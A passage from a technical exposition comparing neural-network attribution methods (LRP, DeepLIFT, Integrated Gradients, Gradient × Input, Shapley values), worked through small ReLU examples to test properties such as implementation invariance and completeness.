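The positive-only rule moves the entire attribution from one feature to the other even though the output is the same, so it violates implementation invariance. Strictly, these two networks agree only for non-negative inputs. Passing each input through its own ReLU first makes them agree everywhere without changing the positive-only attributions.

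The basic rule gives (0, 2) both times. Ancona and colleagues prove that in a network with only ReLU activations, the ε rule with negligible ε assigns each input its value times the slope of the output with respect to that input. The slope depends only on the function the network computes, so two such networks that compute the same function get the same attributions at any point where the slope is defined.

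Sundararajan, Taly and Yan nevertheless name LRP as a method that breaks implementation invariance. Their 2017 paper on Integrated Gradients compares these two networks:

A = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
B = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

The inner parts of A and B differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both networks output 0, so A and B are the same function. At the input (3, 1), both output 1, but the paper gives LRP attributions of (1.5, −0.5) for A and (2, −1) for B.

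These numbers depend on how LRP treats the bias. In A, the last neuron receives 3 from x₁, −1 from x₂ and −1 from its bias. If we leave the bias out of the denominator, the inputs' contributions sum to 2, and the relevance of 1 splits into 1.5 and −0.5. In B, the bias belongs to an earlier neuron, so the last neuron receives 2 and −1, which become the attributions. Bach and colleagues' formula includes the bias in z_j, so both networks get (3, −1). The counterexample applies to a version of LRP that redistributes the bias's share to the inputs, but not to the basic rule as they wrote it.

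Surveys disagree about whether LRP and DeepLIFT are implementation-invariant. In one table of their survey, Sarpong and Commey rate LRP as invariant for "standard rules" and DeepLIFT as invariant for its Rescale rule, but in another they rate both as only conditionally invariant. Nielsen and colleagues rate DeepLIFT as not invariant, without conditions.

The worked examples support the more cautious entries. The basic LRP rule is invariant on ReLU networks, but the αβ rule is not, even though it comes from the original paper. DeepLIFT Rescale, which compares each neuron with its value at the baseline, is not invariant either, because it gives different results for networks A and B. Against the baseline (0, 0), the sum inside the last ReLU of A rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises from 0 to 1, so Rescale halves each contribution and gives (1.5, −0.5). In B, the sum and the output both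 rise from 0 to 1, so Rescale counts each contribution in full and gives (2, −1).

### Should the wiring matter?

A defender of LRP can reply that invariance is the wrong test, because two programs can return the same answer by different steps, and descriptions of those steps should differ. *Playing the Network Backward* similarly distinguishes SHAP, which it treats as explaining what the input features contribute relative to a baseline, with the model as a black box, from backward methods, which explain how relevance moves through the network's internals.

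The reply is fair if the question is about the network's internals. In the original minimum network, x₁ supplies the large positive value and x₂ acts only through a subtraction. In the rewired network, x₂ supplies the large value. Someone who wants to edit or debug the network may need to know which input supplies it.

The positive-only rule can assign relevance to an input that has no effect on the output. In y = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₂), the x₂ terms cancel, so changing x₂ never changes y. At (3, 2) the output is 3, and the basic rule gives (3, 0). The positive-only rule divides the output in proportion to the positive contributions, 3 and 2, and gives (1.8, 1.2). x₂ does pass through the network, but an attribution is usually a statement about the input, and a loan applicant who read that x₂ accounted for 40% of the score would be misled.

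### Biases and the additive claim

Lundberg and Lee list LRP among their six additive methods. They rely on Shrikumar and colleagues' observation that LRP is equivalent to DeepLIFT with every neuron's reference value fixed at zero. DeepLIFT's attributions sum to the change in output, so LRP's should too, with absent features set to zero.

For the threshold neuron y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 2), the basic rule gives 1 to x₁, 2 to x₂ and −1 to the bias. The inputs' relevance sums to 3, but the output rises by only 2 from the baseline. Bach and colleagues give a general formula in which the inputs of neuron j receive total relevance R_j × (1 − b_j/z_j), which here is 2 × 1.5 = 3.

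We can write these numbers as a linear surrogate, since Definition 1 allows any coefficients. If we set φ₀ to 0, the output at the baseline, the surrogate gives 3 for the full input, which is 1 too high. If we set φ₀ to −1, the bias's share, the surrogate is −1 + z′₁ + 2z′₂. This matches the neuron for the full input and for each feature alone, but gives −1 for the empty mask, where the neuron gives 0. So LRP has the additive form here but fails completeness relative to the zero baseline.

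Setting the inputs to 0 does not put "every neuron at zero", because the bias makes the sum inside the threshold neuron −1. Ancona and colleagues state that the ε rule, again with a negligible ε, equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and every activation function outputs 0 for an input of 0. The output at the baseline is then also 0, so the attributions sum to the full change in output. The minimum network meets these conditions. The positive-only rule also gives the right sum for that network, but divides it among the inputs differently than the basic rule does.

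Bach and colleagues mention redistributing the bias's share over the inputs if necessary. For the threshold neuron, dividing the −1 equally gives (0.5, 1.5), which is also the Kernel SHAP result. Dividing it in proportion to the contributions gives (0.67, 1.33). Either way, the sum is now 2.

Redistribution fails, however, if the bias is positive:

| Neuron, at (1, 2) | Rise in output from (0, 0) | Sum under the basic rule | Sum after redistributing the bias |
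|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 2 − 0 = 2 | 3 | 2 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1) | 4 − 1 = 3 | 3 | 4 |

The second neuron already outputs 1 at the baseline. Its bias accounts for that 1 but not for any of the rise, so the bias should keep its share. The first neuron outputs 0 at the baseline, and its bias cancels part of the inputs' contribution. A large network can contain both kinds of neuron, so no single way of treating biases guarantees completeness. The positive-only rule happens to give the correct sum for both neurons, but it fails for ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1) at (1, 1). The output there is 1, the same as at the baseline, yet the rule gives 0.5 to x₁ and 0 to x₂.

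These cases also show that conservation and completeness are different requirements. Strict conservation requires the attributions to sum to f(x), and completeness requires them to sum to f(x) − f(x′), so the totals are equal only if the baseline output f(x′) is 0. Sarpong and Commey state that conservation implies completeness, but their derivation ends with f(x), so it also needs f(x′) = 0.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

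Many rules conserve relevance, so we need another reason to prefer one of them. Deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues proposed in 2017, is the best-known attempt to provide that reason.

The 2015 paper by Bach and colleagues describes an alternative to LRP. This method finds a root point r, an input close to x for which the score is 0, and approximates the score at x by a straight line from r. The attribution of feature i is then the slope at r for that feature times (xᵢ − rᵢ). The weak step is finding a good root for a whole network. The nearest root may look identical to the original image, which makes the explanation uninformative. A root on the line between the image and one of another class may not look like a natural image.

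Deep Taylor decomposition avoids this search by expanding one neuron at a time, where roots are easy to calculate. If a ReLU neuron has non-negative inputs and a bias that is not positive, shrinking all the positively weighted inputs by the same fraction until the neuron's sum reaches 0 gives a root. The linear approximation from that root gives exactly the positive-only rule, so what was a rule of thumb follows from Taylor's theorem, given this choice of root.

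The threshold neuron shows how much depends on that choice. Every point with x₁ + x₂ = 1 is a root, and both slopes are 1, so the attributions are simply the distances from the root to (1, 2) along each axis:

| How to choose the root | Root | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink both inputs by the same fraction | (0.33, 0.67) | (0.67, 1.33) |
| Take the nearest root | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Lower both inputs, x₂ three times as far | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 1.5) |
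| Lower x₂ only | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |

All four sum to 2. Taylor's theorem is equally satisfied with each, so something else has to justify the choice.

Sixt and Landgraf develop this objection in *A Rigorous Study of the Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022). They wanted to understand why some methods based on the theory seem to ignore a network's later layers. They found that if the root points stay fixed while the input varies slightly, the decomposition reduces to little more than the slope times the input. If the root points may move with the input, one can choose them to justify any explanation. The roots that lead to the positive-only rule move with the input, so the theory permits that rule but also permits others.

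Sixt and Landgraf also checked the roots in actual networks. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of its regions, and a straight-line approximation is reliable only within one region. The roots they examined lay outside the input's region. This problem is separate from the freedom to choose a root, so fixing that choice by convention would not solve it.

The theory also has a narrow scope. Ancona and colleagues note that it assumes there is no negative evidence in the input and produces only positive attributions, an assumption that did not hold for their tasks. It also leaves the general αβ rule unexplained. *Playing the Network Backward* explains the rule for ReLU networks with a game in which two players trace a path from the output back to the inputs. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is chooses the next neuron at random, with larger contributions more likely, and a negative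 weight passes the turn to the opponent. If steps that keep the turn and steps that pass it are weighted suitably, an input's attribution is the output times the difference between how much the two players' paths reach that input. The game reproduces the αβ rule for every permitted α and β, so it explains what the rule computes but gives no reason to prefer (2, 0) to any other answer for the minimum network.

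## Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients

For the minimum network, the basic LRP rule gave (0, 2), which is each input's value times the slope of the output with respect to that input. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar et al., 2016) introduced this multiplication as an attribution method, Gradient × Input, originally to make attribution maps sharper. Integrated Gradients also multiplies by a slope, but it uses the average slope along the path from the baseline to the input.

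### Multiplying each value by its slope

Gradient × Input gives feature i the attribution

φᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ,

where ∂f/∂xᵢ is the slope of the output with respect to xᵢ at the input x. At (3, 2), the minimum network returns x₂, so the slopes are 0 and 1 and the attributions are (0, 2). At (1, 2), the threshold neuron has a slope of 1 for both inputs, so the attributions are (1, 2). These sum to 3, although the output rose by only 2 from the baseline.

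The sum is correct for the minimum network because that network has no biases. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number α multiplies every weighted sum by α, and ReLU(αz) = αReLU(z), so the output is also multiplied by α:

f(αx) = αf(x).

Now differentiate both sides with respect to α. The right side gives f(x). By the chain rule, the left side gives the sum of each xᵢ times the slope at αx. Setting α = 1 gives

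Σ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ = f(x).

This is Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions. The output at the all-zero baseline is 0 in such a network, so the attributions satisfy completeness.

A bias breaks the first step. Doubling the input (1, 2) to (2, 4) raises the threshold neuron's output from 2 to 5 instead of 4, because the bias stays at −1. Srinivas and Fleuret prove in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) that the biases of a ReLU network account for exactly the missing amount:

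f(x) = Σ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σ b_k × ∂f/∂b_k,

where the second sum runs over all the biases. For the threshold neuron, this is 3 + (−1) × 1 = 2. The −1 is the same share that the basic LRP rule assigned to the bias.

In a network with biases, Gradient × Input can assign zero attribution to the only feature that matters. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so x gets an attribution of 0, even though moving x from 0 to 2 changes the output. This violates a property they call sensitivity, which requires that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution.

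### Averaging the slope along a path

Integrated Gradients gives feature i the attribution

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα, with the slope taken at x′ + α(x − x′).

As α goes from 0 to 1, this point moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, and the integral is the average slope along that line. In the flat example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so the average is ½. Multiplying by x − x′ = 2 attributes the full output change of 1 to x.

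For the threshold neuron, the line consists of the points (α, 2α), where the weighted inputs sum to 3α. The neuron outputs 0 until 3α exceeds 1, so both slopes are 0 for the first third of the line and 1 for the rest. Each slope averages 2/3, so the attributions are (2/3, 4/3), which sum to 2. For the minimum network, x₂ is the smaller input along the whole line, so the slopes stay at 0 and 1, and Integrated Gradients also gives (0, 2).

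The method also handles the biases that LRP had problems with. ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1) is active along the whole line from the baseline to (1, 2), so the attributions are (1, 2), which sum to the output's rise of 3. For ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1) at (1, 1), where the positive-only rule gave the wrong total, Integrated Gradients gives (1, −1). These sum to 0, which is correct because the output is the same at the baseline and the input.

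Completeness follows from the chain rule. Let h(α) be the output at the point x′ + α(x − x′). Then

h′(α) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ.

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives h(1) − h(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Integrating each feature's term on the right gives that feature's attribution.

The proof needs f to be continuous, because a jump in the output would add to f(x) − f(x′) without appearing in any slope. Sundararajan and colleagues also require that the slopes be discontinuous only on a negligible set of points, a condition that networks of ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling layers meet. The line from the baseline to the input may still run along a kink. At (2, 2), the minimum network's two inputs are equal along the whole line, so the attributions depend on the slope that the software assigns to ReLU at 0. With the usual choice of 0, the original network gives (2, 0) and the rewired one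 gives (0, 2). Both attributions are complete, but the two networks compute the same function, so the difference violates implementation invariance.

Apart from such ties, the attributions depend only on the function. DeepLIFT Rescale gave different attributions for the equivalent networks A and B, but Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both.

### Steps and paths

Software replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. With 20 points, the threshold neuron gets (0.7, 1.4), which sums to 2.1 instead of 2. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend comparing the sum of the attributions with the change in output and adding points if the two differ.

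Integrated gradients also revealed a fault in a network that predicts the activity of molecules. Several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions even though they were bonded to different atoms. This happened because the network's architecture did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs.

Other paths from the baseline to the input also give complete attributions, such as those that change one feature at a time. Shapley values average the attributions over every order in which the features can be changed, which gives (1, 1) for the minimum network. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal attributions to symmetric features with equal values. They concede that averaging over several paths, as Shapley values do, satisfies the same axioms, and that preferring one method's result over the other's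 is somewhat subjective.

One reason to prefer Shapley values here is that Integrated Gradients can change sharply between nearly identical inputs. It gives (0, 2) at (2.01, 2) and (2, 0) at (2, 2.01), although the output is 2 at both points. The Shapley values are (1, 1) at both. But estimating them requires running the network on mixtures of the input and the baseline that may look nothing like its training data.

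### How much the biases matter

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove that the two methods give the same attributions, with a zero baseline, in any network that satisfies f(αx) = αf(x). The slopes at αx are then the same as at x, so their average is also the same. They also trained three image classifiers with and without bias terms and measured the average relative difference between the two methods' attributions. Top-5 accuracy is the percentage of images for which the correct label is among the network's five highest-scoring labels.

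| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without | Difference between methods with biases | Difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The small differences that remain without biases come from approximating the integral. With biases, Gradient × Input is a poor substitute for Integrated Gradients, even when all activations are ReLUs. Removing the biases reduces accuracy only slightly here, but Hesse and colleagues warn that this may not hold for every network. A network without biases must also output 0 for an all-zero input.

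In another test, they blurred the pixels that each method ranked lowest and measured the remaining score for the target class. On AlexNet without biases, a random ranking scored 3.81 and the slopes alone scored 3.87, while Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients both scored 7.38. Nearly all of the improvement over a random ranking came from multiplying by the pixel values. But blurring removes a pixel's detail, so the test favours methods that estimate the effect of removing a feature over those that estimate the effect of changing it slightly.

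### LRP as a modified gradient

Ancona and colleagues connect LRP to these methods through a modified chain rule. The ordinary slope of the output with respect to an input is a sum over all paths through the network between them. Each path contributes the product of its weights and of the slopes of the activation functions it passes through. Ancona and colleagues replace each activation's slope with a ratio r(z), where z is the sum inside the neuron:

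modified slope = Σ over paths (product of weights × product of ratios).

Let a(z) be the activation function and r(z) the factor that replaces its slope during backpropagation. If r(z) = a′(z), the result is the ordinary gradient. Using r(z) = a(z)/z instead, and multiplying each input feature's modified gradient by the feature's value, provably gives the ε rule of LRP with negligible ε.

The proof works backward from the output. Let xⱼ be the output of neuron j, zⱼ the sum inside it, and Dⱼ the modified slope of the network's output with respect to xⱼ. Suppose every neuron in a layer has relevance xⱼDⱼ. This is true of the output neuron, whose relevance is its own value and whose modified slope is 1. A neuron i in the previous layer then receives

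Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × xⱼDⱼ = xᵢ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × (xⱼ / zⱼ) × Dⱼ.

Since xⱼ = a(zⱼ), the fraction xⱼ/zⱼ is r(zⱼ), and the last sum is the modified slope with respect to xᵢ. The same form therefore holds for the previous layer and, by repeating the argument layer by layer, for the inputs.

For a ReLU, the ratio is z/z = 1 if z is positive and 0/z = 0 if z is negative, which is the ReLU's slope. At z = 0, *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) sets the ratio to 0 by convention. So if all the activations are ReLUs, the ε rule with negligible ε equals Gradient × Input.

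*Not Just a Black Box* contains an earlier proof for piecewise linear activations, but it holds only if each piece lies on a line through the origin. The function min(z, 1) is piecewise linear, yet at z = 2 its slope is 0 and its ratio of output to input is ½. Sarpong and Commey list the equivalence only for ReLU networks without biases, but the proof also holds with biases as long as zⱼ includes them. For example, both methods give (1, 2) for the threshold neuron.

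### Sigmoid and softplus

For ReLU and tanh, the ratio a(z)/z is also the average slope of the activation between 0 and z, because a(0) = 0. This is not true for the sigmoid, which outputs 0.5 at z = 0, or for softplus, a smooth version of ReLU defined as ln(1 + eᶻ), which outputs about 0.69 there.

| Activation | Slope near z = 0 | Ratio at z = 0.01 | Ratio at z = −0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
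| sigmoid | 0.25 | 50.25 | −49.75 |
| softplus | 0.50 | 69.8 | −68.8 |

A tiny change in z can thus move the sigmoid's ratio from about 50 to about −50 while barely changing the sigmoid's output. The sigmoid always rises with z, but the ratio is negative for every negative z, so attributions can have the wrong sign as well as the wrong size. Ancona and colleagues suspect that these large ratios explain why the ε rule failed with both activations, concentrating its attributions on a few features.

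### Eight methods as local linear fits

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, derive eight methods from the single problem of finding the linear function that best approximates the model in some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and in the loss, which measures how badly the linear function fits. Besides methods already described, the eight include SmoothGrad, which averages the slopes over noisy copies of the input, and C-LIME, a version of LIME that adds noise instead of masking features.

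| Method | Neighbourhood | What the linear function must match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Input plus vanishingly small noise | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus Gaussian noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME | Input plus Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | Input times α, for α from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient × Input | Input times α, for α just below 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Masked inputs, weighted by closeness | Outputs |
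| Kernel SHAP | Masked inputs, weighted by the Shapley kernel | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Inputs with one feature removed | Drops in output |

A linear function has a constant slope w, while the model's slope s varies over the neighbourhood. The average squared difference between them is E[(s − w)²], and its derivative with respect to w is −2E[s − w]. This is 0 when w = E[s], so the best-matching constant slope is the model's mean slope over the neighbourhood.

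For Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, the linear function takes a mask with values between 0 and 1. Each input feature is xᵢ times its mask value, so the slope of f with respect to that mask value is xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. The Integrated Gradients attribution is the mean of this slope along the line from the baseline to the input, where every mask value equals α and α runs from 0 to 1. As the range of α shrinks towards 1, the mean approaches the slope at the input, which is Gradient × Input.

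For x₂ in the threshold neuron, the slope with respect to the mask is 0 on one third of the line and 2 on the other two thirds. The mean slope, 4/3, has an average squared error of 0.89, compared with 1.33 for Gradient × Input's value of 2.

All features must share the same α at each point. If each feature had its own random α between 0 and 1, the mean slopes for the minimum network would be (1, 1.33) instead of (0, 2).

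Matching slopes does not determine the constant φ₀, which Han and colleagues set to the model's output at zero. Integrated Gradients then has the form of Lundberg and Lee's Definition 1, and by completeness, φ₀ and the attributions sum to the model's output at the full input.

### A good fit to slopes can miss the masked outputs

The surrogate behind Integrated Gradients matches slopes on a line where all the features shrink together, whereas LIME and Kernel SHAP match outputs on masked inputs. For the minimum network, that surrogate is 2z′₂, which is exact along the whole line. If both inputs are multiplied by α, the network and the surrogate both give 2α.

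But if we remove x₁ and keep x₂, the surrogate still predicts 2, while the network outputs 0. Over the four masks, the surrogate's squared errors sum to 4, compared with 2 for the Shapley surrogate and 1 for the equal-weight fit. Ancona and colleagues' Sensitivity-n metric compares attributions with the effects of removing features in this way. Integrated Gradients is therefore additive in form and backward in procedure, but it does not fit a surrogate the way LIME and Kernel SHAP do.

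### No free lunch

Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem for explanations. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear function can achieve over all possible inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least d. To prove this, they take the input where the explanation's error is largest. By the definition of d, that error is at least d. The line from the original input to that point is then the other neighbourhood.

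On the four masks of the minimum network, d is 0.5. The network's outputs for the full and empty masks sum to 2, and its outputs for the two single-feature masks sum to 0. These two sums are equal for any linear function, so a linear function's four errors total at least 2. The equal-weight fit achieves this minimum total, with an error of 0.5 on every mask. The Integrated Gradients surrogate has no error on its line but an error of 2 on one mask.

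The theorem only formalises the fact that a linear function can't match a non-linear one everywhere, and the neighbourhood where an explanation fails may contain no inputs of interest. If the model is linear, d is 0 and the theorem rules nothing out. In practice, the theorem implies that the best method depends on what the user wants to know. Predicting what would happen without a feature requires a fit to masked inputs, while predicting the effect of a small change requires a fit close to the input.

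Experiments by Han and colleagues support this advice. The researchers explained 100 predictions of a network that estimates life expectancy from 20 national statistics, then changed the features that each method ranked lowest. When they replaced those features with zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best at identifying unimportant features. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. As in Covert and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, which method does best can depend on how the benchmark alters the input.

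Han and colleagues also recommend choosing a method that recovers the model exactly when the model is linear. For continuous inputs, this favours the plain gradient, which returns the model's weights, over Integrated Gradients, which returns each weight times its input. The criterion is not entirely neutral, because it assumes that the weights are what the user wants. In the example of the two investments, the weights recover the formula, but an investor who wants to know where the capital came from needs the shares. Ancona and colleagues call the weights local attributions and the shares global attributions, and treat them as answers to different questions.

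### Where this leaves LRP

Han and colleagues exclude LRP, along with DeepLIFT, from their framework because its attributions can depend on how a network implements a function, whereas a best fit to a function depends only on the function. This exclusion is too broad for LRP's basic rule on ReLU networks, where the rule equals Gradient × Input. Its attributions there are also the coefficients of a linear function that matches the model's slopes just below the full input. LRP gives the threshold neuron (1, 2), which sums to 3, because the fit uses only points where the neuron is active and leaves out the first third of the line, where the neuron's output stays at 0.

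With sigmoid, softplus or tanh activations, the ratio a(z)/z generally differs from the activation's slope at z, so LRP can no longer be interpreted as a linear fit in this way. The positive-only rule can't be interpreted this way even on ReLU networks, because its attributions for the minimum network change with the wiring, while a fit that depends only on the function would give the same attributions for any wiring that computes the minimum.

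## DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP

LRP's basic rule uses the ratio of a neuron's output to its summed input, and for a sigmoid this ratio can jump from about 50 to about −50. DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) instead uses the ratio of the change in each neuron's output to the change in its summed input, both measured from the baseline. For a sigmoid, this ratio always lies between 0 and 0.25.

### Differences and multipliers

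DeepLIFT explains a prediction in four steps:

1. It runs the network on the baseline and records each neuron's sum and output.
2. It does the same for the input and subtracts the baseline values. The symbol Δ stands for such a difference.
3. It gives each step of the calculation a multiplier, which is the contribution a value makes to the change in the result, divided by the change in that value.
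4. It chains the multipliers from the output back to the inputs, and multiplies each input's total multiplier by the input's own change.

Shrikumar and colleagues compare a multiplier to a slope measured over a finite change instead of an infinitely small one. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) points out that DeepLIFT passes these multipliers backward, whereas LRP passes the relevance itself.

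In a weighted sum, each input's multiplier is its weight. For an activation function with sum z and output y, the **Rescale rule** sets the multiplier to

m = Δy / Δz.

If Δz is close to 0, the ordinary slope takes the place of this ratio. The multipliers then combine in the same way as slopes do. If xᵢ reaches the output through several neurons yⱼ,

m(xᵢ → output) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ → yⱼ) × m(yⱼ → output).

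This chain rule preserves completeness. If we multiply both sides by Δxᵢ and sum over the inputs, the terms m(xᵢ → yⱼ) × Δxᵢ add up to Δyⱼ for each neuron yⱼ, so the total is the sum of m(yⱼ → output) × Δyⱼ over those neurons. This total equals the change in output if completeness holds for the next layer, and the same argument repeats up to the last layer.

In the minimum network, the sum and output of h₁ both rise from 0 to 3, and those of h₂ both rise from 0 to 1, so both ReLUs have a multiplier of 1. The multiplier for x₁ is 1 through h₁ and −1 through h₂, which sum to 0. The multiplier for x₂ is (−1) × (−1) = 1. Multiplying these by the input changes of 3 and 2 gives attributions of (0, 2).

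In the threshold neuron, the sum rises from −1 to 2 and the output from 0 to 2, so the multiplier is 2/3. The attributions are (2/3, 4/3), the same as for Integrated Gradients. The bias is present in both runs and cancels in the subtraction, so DeepLIFT attributes nothing to it.

Shrikumar and colleagues designed the method for two situations in which slopes are misleading. One is saturation, which is why Gradient × Input gave an attribution of 0 for 1 − ReLU(1 − x) where that function is flat. In the two-input version, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1), removing either input alone doesn't change the output, so one-at-a-time removal also gives (0, 0). From the baseline to (1, 1), the sum inside the ReLU falls by 2 and the ReLU's output falls by 1, so Rescale gives each input 0.5.

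Gradient × Input can also jump at a threshold. For ReLU(x − 10), it assigns 0 to x when x is just below 10. When x is just above 10, it assigns slightly more than 10 to x and −10 to the bias, although the output has barely changed. Rescale assigns the whole output to x, so the attribution grows smoothly from 0.

### RevealCancel

When a network computes the minimum of two inputs, Rescale gives all the credit to the smaller one. Shrikumar and colleagues object that this can hide that both inputs matter, and they introduce the RevealCancel rule to correct it.

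RevealCancel splits the change in a neuron's sum into a positive part Δz⁺, the total of all contributions that raise the sum, and a negative part Δz⁻. It then asks what each part does to the output, once with the other part absent and once with it present, and averages the two. With g as the activation function and z₀ as the sum at the baseline,

Δy⁺ = ½[g(z₀ + Δz⁺) − g(z₀)] + ½[g(z₀ + Δz⁻ + Δz⁺) − g(z₀ + Δz⁻)]
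Δy⁻ = ½[g(z₀ + Δz⁻) − g(z₀)] + ½[g(z₀ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − g(z₀ + Δz⁺)].

Inputs on the positive side get the multiplier Δy⁺/Δz⁺, and inputs on the negative side get Δy⁻/Δz⁻.

Only h₂ changes its answer in the minimum network. There x₁ contributes 3 and x₂ contributes −2:

| Part of the sum in h₂ | Effect with the other part absent | Effect with the other part present | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3, from x₁ | 3 − 0 = 3 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 2 |
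| −2, from x₂ | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 3 = −2 | −1 |

The output subtracts h₂, so x₁ gets 3 − 2 = 1 and x₂ gets 0 + 1 = 1. These are the Shapley values. RevealCancel also gives (1, 1) at (2.01, 2) and (2, 2.01), whereas the attributions from Rescale and Integrated Gradients change sharply between those two points.

RevealCancel doesn't change the result for the threshold neuron, because both inputs push the sum up. They form a single positive part of 3, which raises the output by 2, so both get the multiplier 2/3. The attributions are again (2/3, 4/3), while the Shapley values are (0.5, 1.5). RevealCancel can reveal a conflict between positive and negative contributions, but it gives inputs that push in the same direction the same multiplier.

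The name DeepLIFT therefore covers two methods that can give completely different attributions for the same two features, and software does not always offer both. According to its documentation, the *DeepLift* implementation in Captum, a library for explaining neural networks, supports only Rescale. A user who ran it on the minimum network would get (0, 2).

### Where completeness fails

Rescale applies to functions of a single input, but some networks also multiply two signals together. An LSTM, a recurrent network for sequences such as text, does this in its gates. *Not Just a Black Box* presented DeepLIFT as able to handle LSTM units because it still passes a signal through a sigmoid or tanh whose slope is nearly zero. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT failed to give meaningful attributions for recurrent networks with multiplicative gates, and traced the failure to the multiplication.

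Their counterexample is

h(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂).

Take the input (3, 2) and the baseline (0, 0). Both ReLUs output 2 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so h rises from 0 to 4. Rescale gives the first ReLU a multiplier of 2/3, because its sum rises by 3 and its output by 2, and gives the second a multiplier of 1. Ancona and colleagues' version of DeepLIFT replaces slopes only at the activation functions, so the product keeps its ordinary slopes. The slope for each factor is the value of the other factor, which is 2. The attributions are

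x₁: 3 × 2/3 × 2 = 4
x₂: 2 × 1 × 2 = 4.

The attributions sum to 8, twice the change in output, because each factor gets credit for the whole product, as if the other factor were already at its final value. Integrated Gradients increases both factors together and gives (8/3, 4/3), which sums to 4, the actual change in output.

This failure affects the multiplication step, and a different rule for products can repair it. Without such a rule, DeepLIFT may not satisfy completeness in a network with gates.

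### Is DeepLIFT an additive method?

Lundberg and Lee count DeepLIFT as additive because it satisfies completeness. If φ₀ is the output at the baseline and each φᵢ is the corresponding DeepLIFT attribution, the result has the form of Definition 1.

Han and colleagues exclude DeepLIFT from local function approximation, their name for the framework of local linear fits, because its attributions can depend on a network's internal structure. Their appendix groups it with LRP and two other "modified-backpropagation methods". These methods replace gradients with something like finite differences, which, Han and colleagues argue, leaves them without a proper chain rule.

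DeepLIFT has a chain rule for its multipliers, but unlike the chain rule for slopes, its result can depend on how one breaks the function into steps. That is why Rescale gave different attributions for the equivalent networks A and B.

The two classifications are compatible, because Lundberg and Lee's concerns the form of an explanation and Han and colleagues' concerns its fit. The form is very easy to meet, since any list of numbers and any constant define a linear surrogate. For the minimum network, the numbers (5, −3) with φ₀ = 0 satisfy both Definition 1 and completeness. Definition 1 allows bad lists of numbers, though it does exclude other kinds of explanation, such as decision rules or sums with a term for each pair of features.

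Completeness adds little to this. If φ₀ equals the baseline output, completeness makes the surrogate exact for the full mask and the empty mask, but 20 features have more than a million possible masks.

Fit is measurable, and the Shapley kernel gives each single-feature mask a weight of ½ when there are two features:

| Model | Attributions | Source | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum network | (1, 1) | Shapley values, RevealCancel | 1 |
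| Minimum network | (0, 2) | Rescale | 2 |
| Minimum network | (5, −3) | Arbitrary | 17 |
| Threshold neuron | (0.5, 1.5) | Shapley values | 0.25 |
| Threshold neuron | (2/3, 4/3) | Rescale, RevealCancel | 0.28 |

With two features, moving an amount δ from one Shapley value to the other keeps the sum the same and adds δ² to the error. Rescale moves 1 unit in the minimum network, which doubles the error, but only 1/6 in the threshold neuron, which raises the error by about a tenth. So DeepLIFT may be close to the best fit or far from it, and Definition 1 doesn't distinguish these cases.

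Lundberg and Lee also describe DeepLIFT's attribution as the effect of setting an input to its reference value instead of its original value. This is false for Rescale on the minimum network. Setting x₁ to its reference value of 0 lowers the output from 2 to 0, yet Rescale gives x₁ an attribution of 0.

Han and colleagues also require more than a good fit on masks. The surrogate and the model must take the same kind of input, so fitting a function of ones and zeros to a model with continuous inputs, as LIME does, is not true function approximation in their sense. Someone who cares about the effect of removing features doesn't need the inputs to match, because the squared error on masked inputs already measures how well the surrogate captures that effect.

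### From a shared form to a new method

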